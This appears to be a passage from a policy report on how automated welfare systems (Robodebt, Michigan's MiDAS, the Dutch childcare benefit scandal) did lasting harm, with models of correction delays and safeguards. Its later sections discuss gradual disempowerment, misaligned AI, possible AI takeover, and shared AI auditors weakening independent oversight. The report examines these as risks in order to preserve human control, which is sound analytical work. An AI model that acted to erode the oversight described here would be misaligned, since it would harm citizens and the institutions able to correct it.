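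The pilot in the table is unrealistically good, because the government learns everything from it and nobody is hurt. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, studies the opposite situation, in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information. If that were true here, waiting one period would be worse than adopting at once, because the government would face the same odds with half the time left, and adopting then would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2.

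A trial on real people usually falls between these extremes. If it covers one person in twenty and the harm to them lasts, the plan is worth 7.8, almost as much as the harmless pilot. This assumes that a trial this small would reveal the fault, and that the people it harmed would be no easier to restore than anyone else.

Economists measure option value in more than one way. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait from the net value of waiting. With the harmless pilot and no off switch, learning is worth 8 − 2 = 6, while waiting is worth 8 − 4 = 4. Waiting is worth less because the government gives up the first period's expected gains.

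### A loss that nothing can replace

Putting every loss on one scale leaves out differences in kind. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, argues that people mean two things when they call a loss irreversible. Sometimes they mean that they have lost an option, as in the redwood example. At other times they mean that they have lost something unique. Someone who mourns the extinction of a species of tiger may regret the lost option and the large cost, but they also mourn a particular kind of animal that neither money nor another animal can replace.

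This doesn't make the tiger infinitely valuable. As Sunstein points out, parents take some precautions to protect their children and not others, although no parent thinks a child is interchangeable with a sum of money. Option value gives people a reason to pay more for flexibility, and sometimes a figure for how much more. Uniqueness gives no figure, but it affects how people should describe what they are giving up. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) extends the same distinction to public health and medicine.

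In the two-period example, a loss of 30 might consist of small debts that the government can refund, or of one death, and the expected value is 10 either way. Governments have to weigh money against the risk of death, as they do whenever they decide how safe to make a road. But a minister who sees only the expected value cannot tell whether it includes a chance of killing someone. The average also doesn't show that the people who gain are usually different from the people who lose.

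Recoverable control mainly concerns keeping options open, while the limits of restoration mainly concern losing things that can't be replaced. In the housing example, a man lost his life even though the second city kept its options. The rent-setting city lost its options, but no tenant there lost anything irreplaceable.

Flexibility isn't always worth keeping, either. Sunstein notes that societies sometimes make sacrifices to be rid of it, as when they bind themselves with a constitution. A government has more options if it keeps the power to restart a system, but for Australian jobseekers this meant that payment cancellations could resume in October 2026. People who want a stop to last should ask parliament to repeal the power behind the system.

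### Hysteresis and permanence

Some changes can be reversed, but only with difficulty. Hysteresis means that removing the cause of a change does not undo it, so going back is harder than going forward was. Ecologists use the idea to distinguish grassland permanently lost to juniper trees from grassland that people could restore with enough effort. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, describe hysteresis as limited reversibility.

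An agency can get stuck in a similar way. Suppose it pays its caseworkers €22 million a year and replaces them with software that costs €20 million. The supplier later raises the price to €27 million. Going back to caseworkers would now save €5 million a year, but hiring and training them would cost €30 million. An agency that looks five years ahead would save only €25 million, so it keeps software that it would never have bought at that price. At any price between €22 million and €28 million, the agency's choice depends on whether it already uses caseworkers or software, and it goes back to caseworkers only if the price rises above €28 million.

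Dixit (1991), in *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*, defines hysteresis as "permanent effects of temporary shifts" and explains why it matters even when reversal costs little. If conditions may change again, people often do best to avoid that cost and stay where they are. "Permanent" here means the effect outlasts its cause. A large enough change in conditions can still reverse it, as the price rise above €28 million does.

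Households can also remain in debt after an error is corrected. A family that misses a €500 payment because of a false debt may owe €3,000 once creditors add fees. Returning the €500 will not get the family out of trouble, although €3,000 might. No amount of money would undo a death or a lost childhood.

### If every loss is irreversible

A sceptic could object that the word "irreversible" is useless because it applies to everything. Sunstein concedes that this is literally true: "All losses are irreversible, simply because time is linear." Someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis instead of working cannot get that afternoon back. Researchers also use the word loosely. Buhr and colleagues examined 91 scientific articles on environmental change in which reversibility or irreversibility was an important idea, and found that about three-quarters never defined it.

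The objection rules out a sharp line between reversible and irreversible harms, but some harms are still more reversible than others. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, compares changes by how long their effects last, what it costs to revoke them and whether anything can substitute for what is lost. A tax refund that a government withholds for three months and returns with interest does well on all three. A bankruptcy does worse on the first two, and a lost house has only a partial substitute. A death is permanent, no payment can revoke it, and nobody can replace the person.

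Whether a harm is serious is a separate question from whether it is reversible. Irreversibility makes a serious harm worse but adds little to a trivial one. In Sunstein's example, losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but doesn't justify special precautions. A month without income may be temporary and still do great damage.

Returning to the earlier position is also harder for some than for others. A treasury can refund A$2,000 with no noticeable effect on its budget, while the person who had to find that money may need years to recover from paying it. Some harms fade once their cause stops, and others continue until somebody acts. The online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* also draws this distinction. Worry about a letter may pass when the government withdraws it, but an entry on a credit record stays until it expires or someone corrects it. A claim that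 a system is reversible is therefore too vague to check unless it specifies what people can undo, for whom, how soon, and with how much money and effort.

### The harm of not acting

Not adopting a system can also cause harm as irreversible as the deaths that followed Robodebt letters. Suppose a government has software that could find pensioners who have never claimed the heating help they are entitled to. Officials delay it for a year to run a pilot, and a man who would have received the money dies of cold that winter.

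American courts have faced the same difficulty in environmental cases. Sunstein describes how some appeal courts presumed that they should halt projects that might damage the environment, unless halting them would itself do irreparable damage. If a court closed a logging road, for example, forest workers might be unable to remove diseased trees, and the infection could spread through national forests. In that case, a rule against risking irreversible harm would count against both closing the road and using it.

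Lasting benefits can change which option is better in the two-period example. If the first victims go on losing 30 after the stop, adopting now is worth 4 and the pilot 8. But if the people whom a good system helps in the first period gain a further 10 in the second, because the help came in time, adopting a good system at once is worth 30. The expected value of adopting now then rises to 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 60, or 12. The pilot, which delays adoption, is still worth 8, so adopting now is better.

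The objection therefore succeeds against any rule that forbids every risk of irreversible harm, since such a rule could forbid both adopting a system and refusing it. It does not show that the two risks are equal, so somebody still has to estimate how likely and how serious each one is. Some of the people who matter are easy to overlook in that estimate, such as a pensioner who would have benefited from a system that nobody built and who, unlike someone who receives a false debt, has no letter to complain about or show a journalist.

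The objection is weak for debt recovery. Robodebt's main expected benefit was money for the treasury, and a government can usually collect a genuine debt a year later. The people Robodebt wrongly pursued could lose far more in that year than the government would lose by waiting. The objection is much stronger for systems that provide people with food, income or medical treatment.

A government can sometimes get the benefit of a system without its most dangerous part. For example, software could look for pensioners who have not claimed heating money they are entitled to, while officials decide every case in which someone might lose a payment.

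## How does lasting harm build up while a system can still be stopped?

Even when a government can switch off a faulty system at any time, each day it waits can do lasting harm. Ms C, a student and casual worker whose Robodebt debt turned out to be mostly false, asked for a reassessment on 2 November 2016. Glenn records that a debt collection agency demanded the full amount on 9 December. In early January she wrote to the minister that she had lost her job because of stress and had been having suicidal thoughts. Staff corrected the debt on 17 January, eleven weeks after she first asked. Many people waited far longer, but even a fairly quick correction does not restore a lost job.

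Losses like this build up because software can issue wrong decisions much faster than people can correct them. Until a decision is corrected, the person affected can face debt collectors, seizures and worry, and some people lose things in the meantime that no correction can restore. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*, the royal commission found that people drained their retirement savings or used credit cards to pay Robodebt demands. A refund years later returns the sum they paid but not what the savings would have earned.

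Robodebt grew quickly. By the end of 2016, within four months of the full launch, the department had used the online system to send debt notices to 126,571 people, though not all of those debts were wrong. In January 2017, the Ombudsman's office received 87 percent more complaints and enquiries about Centrelink than in July 2016. Most of the notices had therefore gone out before the public reaction was clear.

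### A formula for the losses

A simple model gives the expected number of irreversible losses, H:

H = N(1 − e^(−rL))

N is the number of wrong decisions, L is the number of years until someone corrects them, and r is the yearly rate at which exposed people suffer an irreversible loss because of the decision. If r stays constant, e^(−rL) is the share of people who get through the wait without such a loss. When r and L are small, the number of losses, H, is close to N × r × L, so halving N, r or L roughly halves H.

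Suppose a system makes 40,000 wrong decisions, about as many as Michigan's false accusations, and r is 0.5 percent a year. That rate is invented, because nobody has measured it for any of the three systems. The model gives about 398 irreversible losses if correction takes two years, and about 50 if it takes three months.

| Change | N | r | L | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 0.5% | 2 years | 398 |
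| Correct the decisions sooner | 40,000 | 0.5% | 3 months | 50 |
| Start with a tenth of the cases | 4,000 | 0.5% | 2 years | 40 |
| Halve the risk while people wait | 40,000 | 0.25% | 2 years | 200 |
| All three | 4,000 | 0.25% | 3 months | 2 or 3 |

The table treats all the decisions as made on one day. A real system keeps making them, so delay increases N as well as L. If a system makes 20,000 wrong decisions a year and the government corrects them all on the day the system stops, two years of operation produce about 199 losses and four years about 795. Doubling the time roughly quadruples the losses because twice as many people have waited twice as long on average.

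Losses also continue if the government stops a system without correcting its old decisions. If it stops this system after two years but takes two more to correct those decisions, the expected total is about 595 losses, two-thirds of them after the stop.

### Where the formula fails

The risk probably isn't constant over time. Jarrad Madgwick died on the day he learned of his debt, and for some people the danger may be greatest when the letter arrives. Suppose that 0.2 percent of the 40,000 suffer an irreversible loss at once, and the rest then face the same yearly risk as before. Correcting the decisions in three months instead of two years cuts the total number of losses from about 477 to about 130. But 80 of those losses happen before any correction could prevent them, so avoiding them would take a check before the notice goes out or a less frightening way of raising the question.

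For other people the risk rises as they wait. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes how the tax office told a mother, Gerda, to repay €1,500 a month, more than she earned. Penalties raised the family's debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and their two daughters went into care. The article does not establish that the debt caused the placement. Still, a family has fewer ways to get out of a debt of €170,000 than one of €30,000, so the later months of waiting may be the most dangerous for such families.

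The formula also assigns everyone the same risk, although a person with savings can survive a wrong demand that would ruin someone without savings. It is useful for comparing safeguards, but it can't estimate how many people a real system harmed.

### Why detection was slow

The first part of L is the detection lag, the time from a system's first wrong decisions until someone who can stop the system accepts that those decisions are wrong. Several features of the three systems lengthened this lag.

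The first was the burden of proof. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that Robodebt had shifted this burden from the government to recipients. When someone could not find an old payslip, an incorrect debt stayed in place, and it looked the same as a correct one in the department's records.

Glenn describes Ms H, who received a demand for A$5,874.53 because tax data showed her working for one business for a whole year. She had left in November 2010, and the business had since changed hands several times. Staff told her that without payslips and a separation certificate there was nothing she could do. But Centrelink had contacted the business in December 2010 and recorded the date she left. After a manual reassessment, she owed nothing.

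Glenn was partly reassured because about 20 percent of the people contacted turned out to have no debt, about the same share as under the old manual process. But that figure included only people who managed to explain the discrepancy. The department had never estimated how many of the remaining debts were too high.

Dutch and Michigan claimants carried a similar burden. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the Dutch House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry report, found that lawmakers had made individuals responsible for managing the risks of complicated rules. In Michigan, many people did not know what they had to disprove. State auditors found that the agency had failed to give proper notice of fraud findings in 2014, so people could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

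Those who did appeal usually won only their own case. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that Michigan's appeals backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, though it had begun to grow before MiDAS started. One lawyer described travelling to fraud hearings with clients who had taken time off work, only to find the case dismissed, which cleared the client without anyone having to explain how the false accusation came about.

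Open Minds reports that judges upheld fraud in only 8 percent of the appeals. Innocent people are more likely to appeal, so this does not mean 92 percent of all findings were wrong. But an agency has good reason to stop and examine its method when it loses nine out of ten fraud appeals.

Dutch officials made the same mistake with a whole group of families. In 2017 the responsible minister and his officials treated the National Ombudsman's report on 232 families as an isolated case that they had largely resolved. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) describes a memo, written five months before the Ombudsman reported, in which an internal adviser recommended compensating the parents. Managers rejected the advice, and the minister did not see the memo. His successor did not learn until the summer of 2019 how many other groups of parents had been treated the same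 way.

Even clear rulings against Robodebt did not change how similar cases were handled. The royal commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in Terry Carney's tribunal decisions and others like them, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the dispute public. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the commission's finding that neither of the two departments involved had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions or bringing important ones to senior officials.

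In the Netherlands, rulings spread efficiently but were wrong. The government's lawyer advised in 2009 that officials could reduce a parent's benefit in proportion to the unpaid contribution, and called the strict alternative only "arguable". The tax authority chose the strict alternative, and the Council of State, the highest court in these cases, let it stand. Officials then also applied it to administrative errors. Better circulation of rulings would have helped in Australia, where a tribunal had spotted the error, but it would not have helped Dutch parents until the Council of State changed its mind.

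Shame also kept people quiet. One person told the 2024 Dutch inquiry that they had been labelled a fraudster and later cleared by an appeal tribunal, and that most people around them still did not know. Rachel Siewert, who chaired an Australian Senate inquiry into Robodebt, told Pro Bono Australia (2017) that many submissions were confidential or anonymous, which she took as a sign of intimidation. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia avoid language that reinforces the stigma of receiving benefits. People who hide a repayment demand are less likely to find out that their neighbours have received one too. It is unclear how much this delayed detection, since many others did complain.

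Officials also had a financial reason not to look closely at whether the payments they cut were really incorrect. The Dutch tax authority received €25 million for extra checks in 2013 on condition that it recoup the money every year by cutting incorrect payments. If managers had found that many of the payments were correct, they would have had more trouble recouping the money that paid for their staff.

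### Start small and set a stop rule

A small first release limits the number of cases affected while officials learn whether a system works. Glenn recommended that the department evaluate Robodebt fully before expanding it, and then expand it in stages. The department had started with 1,000 cases, but moved to full automation about two months later.

The manual year before that was a poor trial, because officers spoke to people and the discrepancies were more likely to be real debts. Officials can learn little about the full system from a trial that covers easier cases and gives people more help.

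Officials running a trial also need to check whether the decisions are correct, rather than wait for irreversible losses to appear. At the invented rate used above, 1,000 wrong decisions would produce about one such loss in three months. Glenn suggested that the department test a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had never replied.

Such a sample could trigger an automatic stop. Suppose that every month independent staff rework 30 random decisions, and the agency must stop issuing new ones if four or more are wrong. If a fifth of decisions are wrong, the first check has an 88 percent chance of stopping the system. If only 2 percent are wrong, each check has about a 0.3 percent chance of stopping it needlessly. Robodebt's averaged debts and MiDAS's automatic fraud findings, which had error rates above 90 percent in official reviews, would almost certainly have failed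 the first check. The staff would have to check decisions against the law, because the software behind Australia's later jobseeker penalties could follow the department's own rules and still be unlawful.

A slow rollout leaves real overpayments uncollected. Before Robodebt, staff could investigate only the discrepancies that looked most serious, and some of the others were genuine debts. A staged release would have left many of these debts uncollected for another year or two, and some would have become impossible to collect. The old process would also have had to run alongside the new one.

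### Make someone look, and make someone act

The royal commission did not recommend an automatic stop of this kind, but it proposed that the government consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, in its *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

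Audits have a mixed record in these cases. Michigan's auditors published their criticisms of MiDAS in 2016, after the automatic fraud findings had ended. They criticised the agency again in January 2017, in what the Associated Press counted as at least the fifth such audit since 2011. In Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the 2017 recommendations seven months before the government abandoned averaging. Those recommendations concerned how usable, transparent and fair the online system was, and improvements of that kind could not make the debts lawful.

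An audit shortens L only if the auditor examines the basic method and somebody has to act on the findings. Tribunal rulings take less work to use as warnings, since tribunal members have already studied the cases. The commission recommended that officials bring significant rulings to their department heads, and that the tribunal publish them.

Progress has been slow. The Ombudsman's 2024 investigation found that most of the four agencies it examined still had no agency-wide way of learning from tribunal decisions. That October, the Department of Social Services announced that it would review another group of debts using its own reading of the law, although a tribunal decision in August had cast doubt on its method. A department may disagree with a tribunal, but it should then appeal, as the Federal Court said of Robodebt, so that a court can settle the question. An appeal takes money and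 staff time, but far less than running an unlawful scheme for years.

### Hold back the consequences

An agency can also reduce r, which makes people safer even before anyone notices a mistake. One method is suspensive effect, a rule that the state does not enforce a disputed decision until the dispute is settled. The royal commission recommended that Services Australia not start or continue debt recovery during a dispute unless the law expressly allows it.

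Under Robodebt, Centrelink gave one woman, Ms B, more time to find her documents, but a debt collector contacted her anyway. In the Netherlands, Menno Snel, the junior finance minister, agreed in the summer of 2019 to let forced recoveries continue, although he knew that more groups of parents were affected. Parliament made him suspend the recoveries that November.

A rule that protects people only if they dispute a debt misses those who cannot respond. Ms G received a Robodebt notice a few days before she gave birth. Her baby was ill in hospital, and by the time she could deal with the debt five weeks later, it was already with debt collectors. For people like her, the protection has to start automatically and last until an official has spoken to them or properly checked the file.

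Some people who owe money will dispute the debt only to gain time. Suppose 100,000 people dispute debts averaging A$2,000, and half of them really owe the money. Collecting that A$100 million a year late costs the government A$4 million at 4 percent interest. If 5 percent of the money also becomes uncollectable, the total cost is A$9 million, or A$180 for each of the 50,000 people protected from having money wrongly taken. These figures are invented, but the cost would probably be modest for ordinary debts.

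It could be much higher for organised fraud. The gang whose crimes hardened Dutch policy in 2013 had used fake addresses to claim benefits, and a gang like that could vanish with the money within a year. In such cases, a government could ask a judge to freeze the money quickly, without removing everyone else's protection.

Another safeguard is a minimum income that the state cannot touch. Dutch parents could in principle get a repayment plan based on what they could afford. Their payments ended after two years, although officials could deduct the remaining debt from benefits and tax refunds for another three years. But parents accused of intent or gross negligence had to repay the whole debt in 24 equal monthly instalments, which for a debt of €30,000 means €1,250 a month.

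Officials rejected about two-thirds of requests for affordable repayment plans on the grounds that parents had acted with intent or gross negligence. A later random check found that 94 percent of these labels were unjustified by current standards. In a 2016 memo, officials proposed applying the label automatically to parents who owed more than €3,000, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests. It is not known whether anyone carried out the proposal. Protecting a parent's income is of little use if officials can end the protection by making an accusation, so it should last at least until a court has found fraud.

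The state would lose some genuine debts this way. In the Dutch case, claims from 2005 to 2012 against people with the label still stood at €192 million. Even if every claim had been valid, writing them all off would have cost less than 2 percent of the €11.3 billion the government later budgeted for putting the scandal right.

### Put a person before the seizure

Human review before the state takes wages or cuts a payment could catch errors that the affected person never reports. FOX 17 reported that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency promised that, from the autumn of 2015, employees would double-check MiDAS's findings. The agency later reversed nearly half of the old fraud findings it examined in early 2017. If staff had checked these cases before collecting, they might have spared the people whose findings were reversed a false demand. The checks would also have delayed collection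 from the rest, most of whom had presumably received money they should not have.

Having a human in the process is not enough, because the reviewer also needs time to read the file and the legal power to reach a different answer. In Ms H's case, a compliance officer reviewed the debt and wrongly concluded that she had worked all year. The Dutch officials who handled parents' objections were not independent enough of the colleagues who had made the original decisions, and they had little room to be lenient. In 2004 the Dutch cabinet had rejected a clause for cases of exceptional hardship because the benefits office had so many payments to make that it was supposed to run like a machine.

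If officials had spent two hours reviewing each of the 783,000 interventions planned for Robodebt in 2016–17, the department would have needed about 980 full-time reviewers. At A$100,000 each, they would have cost A$98 million a year. That is a little under a third of the average yearly saving the government expected from the whole package, so a scheme that recovered real debts could have afforded them.

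Weak enforcement is expensive too. WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reports that Michigan paid more than US$245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's reply, *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023), says that its crackdown on fraud had recovered more than US$90 million and led to 90 convictions. Michigan Capitol Confidential adds that the agency may have failed to charge another US$840 million in penalties, and that auditors found it had programmed MiDAS incorrectly. These accounts do not link the losses to the safeguards that followed the false accusations, and the pandemic put unusual pressure on the agency. But the sums are large enough that a government cannot stop looking for fraud.

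Checking claims before paying them avoids some of this conflict, because the state does not have to recover money it has not paid. Until 2011 the Dutch tax authority's computers could verify claims only after payment, sometimes five years later, when a small error could have grown into a debt of several years' benefit. When the government increased advance checks in 2013, the responsible minister warned parliament that honest applicants might wait longer for their money. A parent who needs the benefit to pay for next month's childcare may lose their job while waiting.

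## Do these cases show that functions given to AI can be taken back?

Smaller trials and human checks help only while people can still stop a system and manage without it. Some researchers expect AI to gradually weaken that ability. If they are right, these three fairly simple welfare systems may be a poor guide to what happens when governments hand over much more to AI.

### Why a state might respond less to its people

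Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces them there, without any AI system seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start with two reasons why governments serve their people: people can vote, protest and sue, and governments need them to earn taxable wages, staff offices and serve in the army. They think this need may matter more than the votes but is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

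For the state, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI does more of the work, so more tax revenue comes from AI profits and less from wages.
2. The government then loses less money when its citizens are badly educated, ill or angry, and has less reason to spend on them or give way to them.
3. AI also takes over administration, policing and parts of the law, where human officials could once use discretion or refuse an order.
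4. Elections continue, but voters and even politicians find it harder to understand or change what the government does.

The nearest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxing its people, and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, relies on the same example but overstates it by describing most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Many Saudis and Omanis are comfortable but have little political power, which fits the thesis better than poverty would. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so oil money alone does not make a government ignore its citizens. But Norway still needs its people's work, and a state that ran on AI might not.

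Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why the public's loss of influence could become permanent. People usually use one institution to correct another, for example by asking the state to restrain companies. If AI makes companies richer and less dependent on workers, they can spend some of that money on influencing the state. Fixing the problem in one place can also shift it elsewhere. If a government supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, for example, those people depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Countries that keep people in charge may also fall behind countries that don't. By the time the public wants its influence back, a strike would do the government little harm, and AI surveillance might let it break up protests before they grew.

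They call the result "effectively irreversible" and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for permanence, which requires that people have lost their influence and have also permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it, even if they remain numerous and prosperous. In this report's terms, they would have lost recoverable control and could never rebuild it.

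The welfare cases offer a small test of the idea that governments respond to the people they need. People on unemployment benefit pay little tax at the time, and Australia and Michigan were slow to put things right for them. The Dutch case fits less well. Parents had to work or study to get childcare benefit, so many of them were taxpayers, yet the Dutch authorities went on recovering money from them for the longest.

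### Replies to the thesis

The fullest reply, the online essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some will still own the companies, land and computers. Income from AI would go to these owners, and governments could tax it. A few owners and officials might become extremely powerful, but for everyone to lose control, the essay argues, AI systems would probably have to be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their users do not share. Its author guesses that universal disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

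The essay is a set of rough notes, and the factor of ten is a guess. Its main point is still good, because Kulveit and colleagues say little about how the heads of leading states and AI companies would lose control of systems that serve them faithfully. But it gives the rest of the population little comfort, since a person who wants to take a welfare decision back from a machine is no better off if only a dozen executives and ministers can do so.

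The essay also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Robodebt offers some support for this, because a competent adviser with no career to protect might have told ministers in 2014 that averaging was unlawful and kept telling them. But the argument depends on people being able to tell whether an AI is well aligned before they come to depend on it.

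*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions whether AI will progress without interruption, as it says Kulveit and colleagues and related work assume. An interruption would leave some functions with people, but it would not return those that governments had already given away. A government can also become dependent on software much simpler than today's AI.

In an online discussion of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader wanted more evidence and more concrete scenarios. A co-author largely agreed, and added that the process might also make an AI takeover more likely. Later work describes some of the steps in that process. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), managers adopt AI to keep up with competitors, then need more AI to keep up with the pace it sets. Each decision saves time or money and looks sensible when they make it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people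 will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win while their human members mostly go along with the AI, important work could drift away from human values even though a person is still formally in charge.

Something like this has already happened on a small scale, when Australia unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' payments. An official handled every case, but software carried out the final step.

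### The argument from the welfare cases

The reassuring argument can now be set out in full:

1. In these cases, governments gave public functions to machines.
2. When the machines did badly, people with no control over the software made the governments take the functions back.
3. The cases are a fair guide to what happens when automation fails.
4. Whatever made the reversals possible will still exist when governments give functions to AI.
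5. So if AI performs a function badly, people will be able to take it back.

The opening premise holds for Michigan and mostly for Australia, but hardly for the Netherlands. The two remaining cases both involved software that followed fixed rules.

There is good evidence that outsiders can make a government stop, since claimants, legal aid lawyers, journalists and judges all did so. Elections did less. They helped to expose what had happened in Australia, but they did not stop the practices in either Australia or the Netherlands. Australian voters re-elected the government in May 2019, while Robodebt was running, and that government abandoned averaging six months later. A change of government in 2022 then led to the royal commission. In the Netherlands, the largest party in the cabinet that resigned over the scandal won the most seats again two months later.

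It is less clear whether these governments took the functions back. Australian staff had only ever been able to investigate a small share of the income discrepancies, so returning to the old method meant leaving most of them unexamined. The government could do this because an unexamined discrepancy costs the treasury money but does not leave anyone hungry. Michigan stopped MiDAS from finding fraud automatically, which the state could do without, but kept using it to process the claims through which people were paid.

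A serious weakness in the argument is that some services, such as a city's water supply, can't be suspended the way parking fines can. If AI ran a country's benefit payments or hospital admissions, stopping it would be safe only if people were ready to take over the same day.

### The failures nobody found

These cases are famous because somebody discovered the errors, so they are a biased sample. Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments run 100 harmful systems, people discover the errors in 30 of them, and governments stop 27 of those. Someone who studied only the known cases would conclude that nine in ten harmful systems get stopped, although the true figure is 27 in 100. Nobody knows the real numbers, and further study of Robodebt would not reveal them, because Robodebt is one of the systems whose errors people discovered.

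Some failures seem to stay hidden for a long time. Australia's unlawful payment cancellations were discovered only because outside lawyers happened to be advising on something else, and they might otherwise have continued for years.

Errors are even harder to find when they deprive people of something they never knew they could have. Panteia's *Hoe burgers toeslagen ervaren* (2026), a study for the Dutch finance ministry, cites an estimate that people left more than €1 billion in benefits unclaimed in 2021, when the government paid out €15.5 billion. As far as anyone knows, software didn't cause this, since people have to apply for the money themselves. But it shows that people can miss out on large sums without receiving a letter to complain about. An AI system that failed to offer people what they were entitled to, without telling them, could do similar damage and attract very few lawsuits.

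To get an unbiased sample, researchers would have to pick automated systems at random, for example from a public register, and audit them whether or not anyone had complained.

### What made reversal possible, and would it last?

Kulveit and colleagues dispute the remaining premise, that the means of reversal will survive. At least five conditions helped reversal in the welfare cases, and AI would affect each differently.

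| Condition | In the welfare cases | If AI spread through the state |
|---|---|---|
| Victims could notice the error | They received demands that they knew or suspected were false | Would hold for false demands, but not for help that nobody offered |
| One explanation covered many cases | A court could reject averaging once, for everybody | Might fail if a model weighed each case differently |
| Outsiders reached their own view | Judges, tribunal members and ombudsmen did not use the agency's software to decide | Would weaken if they relied on the same AI as the agency |
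| The government gave way | It obeyed courts and feared scandal | Depends on whether it still needed public consent |
| People could do the work, or leave it undone | Staff had recently done it by hand, and much of it could wait | Would fail for essential work once trained staff had gone |

If a judge and an auditor each miss one unlawful system in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. If they both rely on the same AI, and it also misses one in five, the second check adds nothing and a fifth of the unlawful systems get through. A shared AI that missed fewer than one in 25 would still do better than the judge and auditor working without it.

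Software could have read every tribunal decision against Robodebt on the day it came out, so AI that wrote audits might have caught Robodebt years earlier. But when a shared AI misses a fault, every agency that uses it may miss the same fault, and there may be nobody like Terry Carney, the tribunal member who ruled against averaging, to look at the case differently. Governments could reduce this danger by giving courts and auditors a different AI from the one they check, and by having people examine a random sample of cases without AI.

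The loss of trained staff is a simpler and probably more common problem. If a department stops hiring caseworkers and 15 percent leave each year, only 44 percent remain after five years. Australia took about that long to stop Robodebt after the first warning. A department that delayed as long would have lost more than half the caseworkers it needed to replace a faulty system.

Slow changes do leave time to respond, as *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* claims, and people understand a problem better once it has begun. But Dutch parents faced wrongful recoveries of benefits for more than a decade before the National Ombudsman's 2017 report. Time helps only if people act before they lose the means to do so. In the welfare cases those means stayed roughly constant. For example, judges could still rule on income averaging after Robodebt had been running for three years. Kulveit and colleagues,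 however, describe a process in which the means shrink while people wait.

The cases therefore support only the conclusion that a state with independent courts, a free press and trained staff can stop a faulty system, provided that someone finds the fault and the system's work can wait. They don't show whether a state could do the same if AI had a part in all of those institutions, because none of the three systems was part of the courts or the press.

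### Does irreversible harm mean irreversible loss of control?

A pessimist might draw the opposite lesson, that because people died and their deaths cannot be undone, giving functions to machines must also risk an irreversible loss of control.

A government can still switch off a system after it has done irreversible harm. Rhys Cauzzo's death was final for him and his family, but the Australian government could have switched off Robodebt on the day he died, and it did so almost three years later. Similarly, parliaments can still lower the speed limit even though every road death is irreversible.

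*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises the philosopher Bales's distinction between two ways AI might take power from people. It might incapacitate them, by undermining their power to get things they want, or disenfranchise them, by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. A false fraud finding can severely incapacitate one person without disenfranchising voters. In Michigan, Nancy DeRocco lost much of her power over her own life when a supposed debt of about US$3,000 led to bankruptcy, but the state's voters kept their power.

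Even many deaths or bankruptcies would not by themselves show that a function can't be taken back, unless they removed the people or institutions able to stop the system. The pessimist has a stronger argument in how harm affects the survivors. People whom the state has badly hurt may stop applying, complaining or voting. If enough of them do, the next faulty system will meet less resistance and be harder to stop.

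### Do people harmed by the state withdraw from it?

The best evidence on withdrawal comes from the Netherlands. *Behoeftenonderzoek onder mogelijk gedupeerden van de kinderopvangtoeslag* (van der Grient and Kay, 2021), a survey for the government's recovery agency, covered 1,085 parents who had come forward as possible victims. Sixty-four percent had little or no trust in the government, and half of them had none. The 12 percent who did trust it were the parents the affair had hurt least.

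Fifty-three percent were afraid to apply for childcare benefit or other benefits again, and 37 percent wanted little or no contact with the government. Forty-three percent also had little or no trust in their municipality, although the tax authority, not the municipalities, had reclaimed the money.

These figures have no baseline, since nobody had asked the same parents before the recoveries began. The survey may understate distrust among victims as a whole, because the agency's own staff conducted the telephone interviews and people who wanted nothing more to do with the government were presumably the least likely to register as victims or answer the phone. On the other hand, some of the parents had not yet heard whether they counted as victims.

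The children seem to have learned the same fear. One parent told the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen that her children did not dare ask for help because they might have to deal with child protection again. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired the second Dutch parliamentary inquiry, said nobody could repair people's feeling that the rule of law had not applied to them. He thought that some people's trust in the branches of the state could not be restored, and if he is right, lost trust is one of the irreversible harms.

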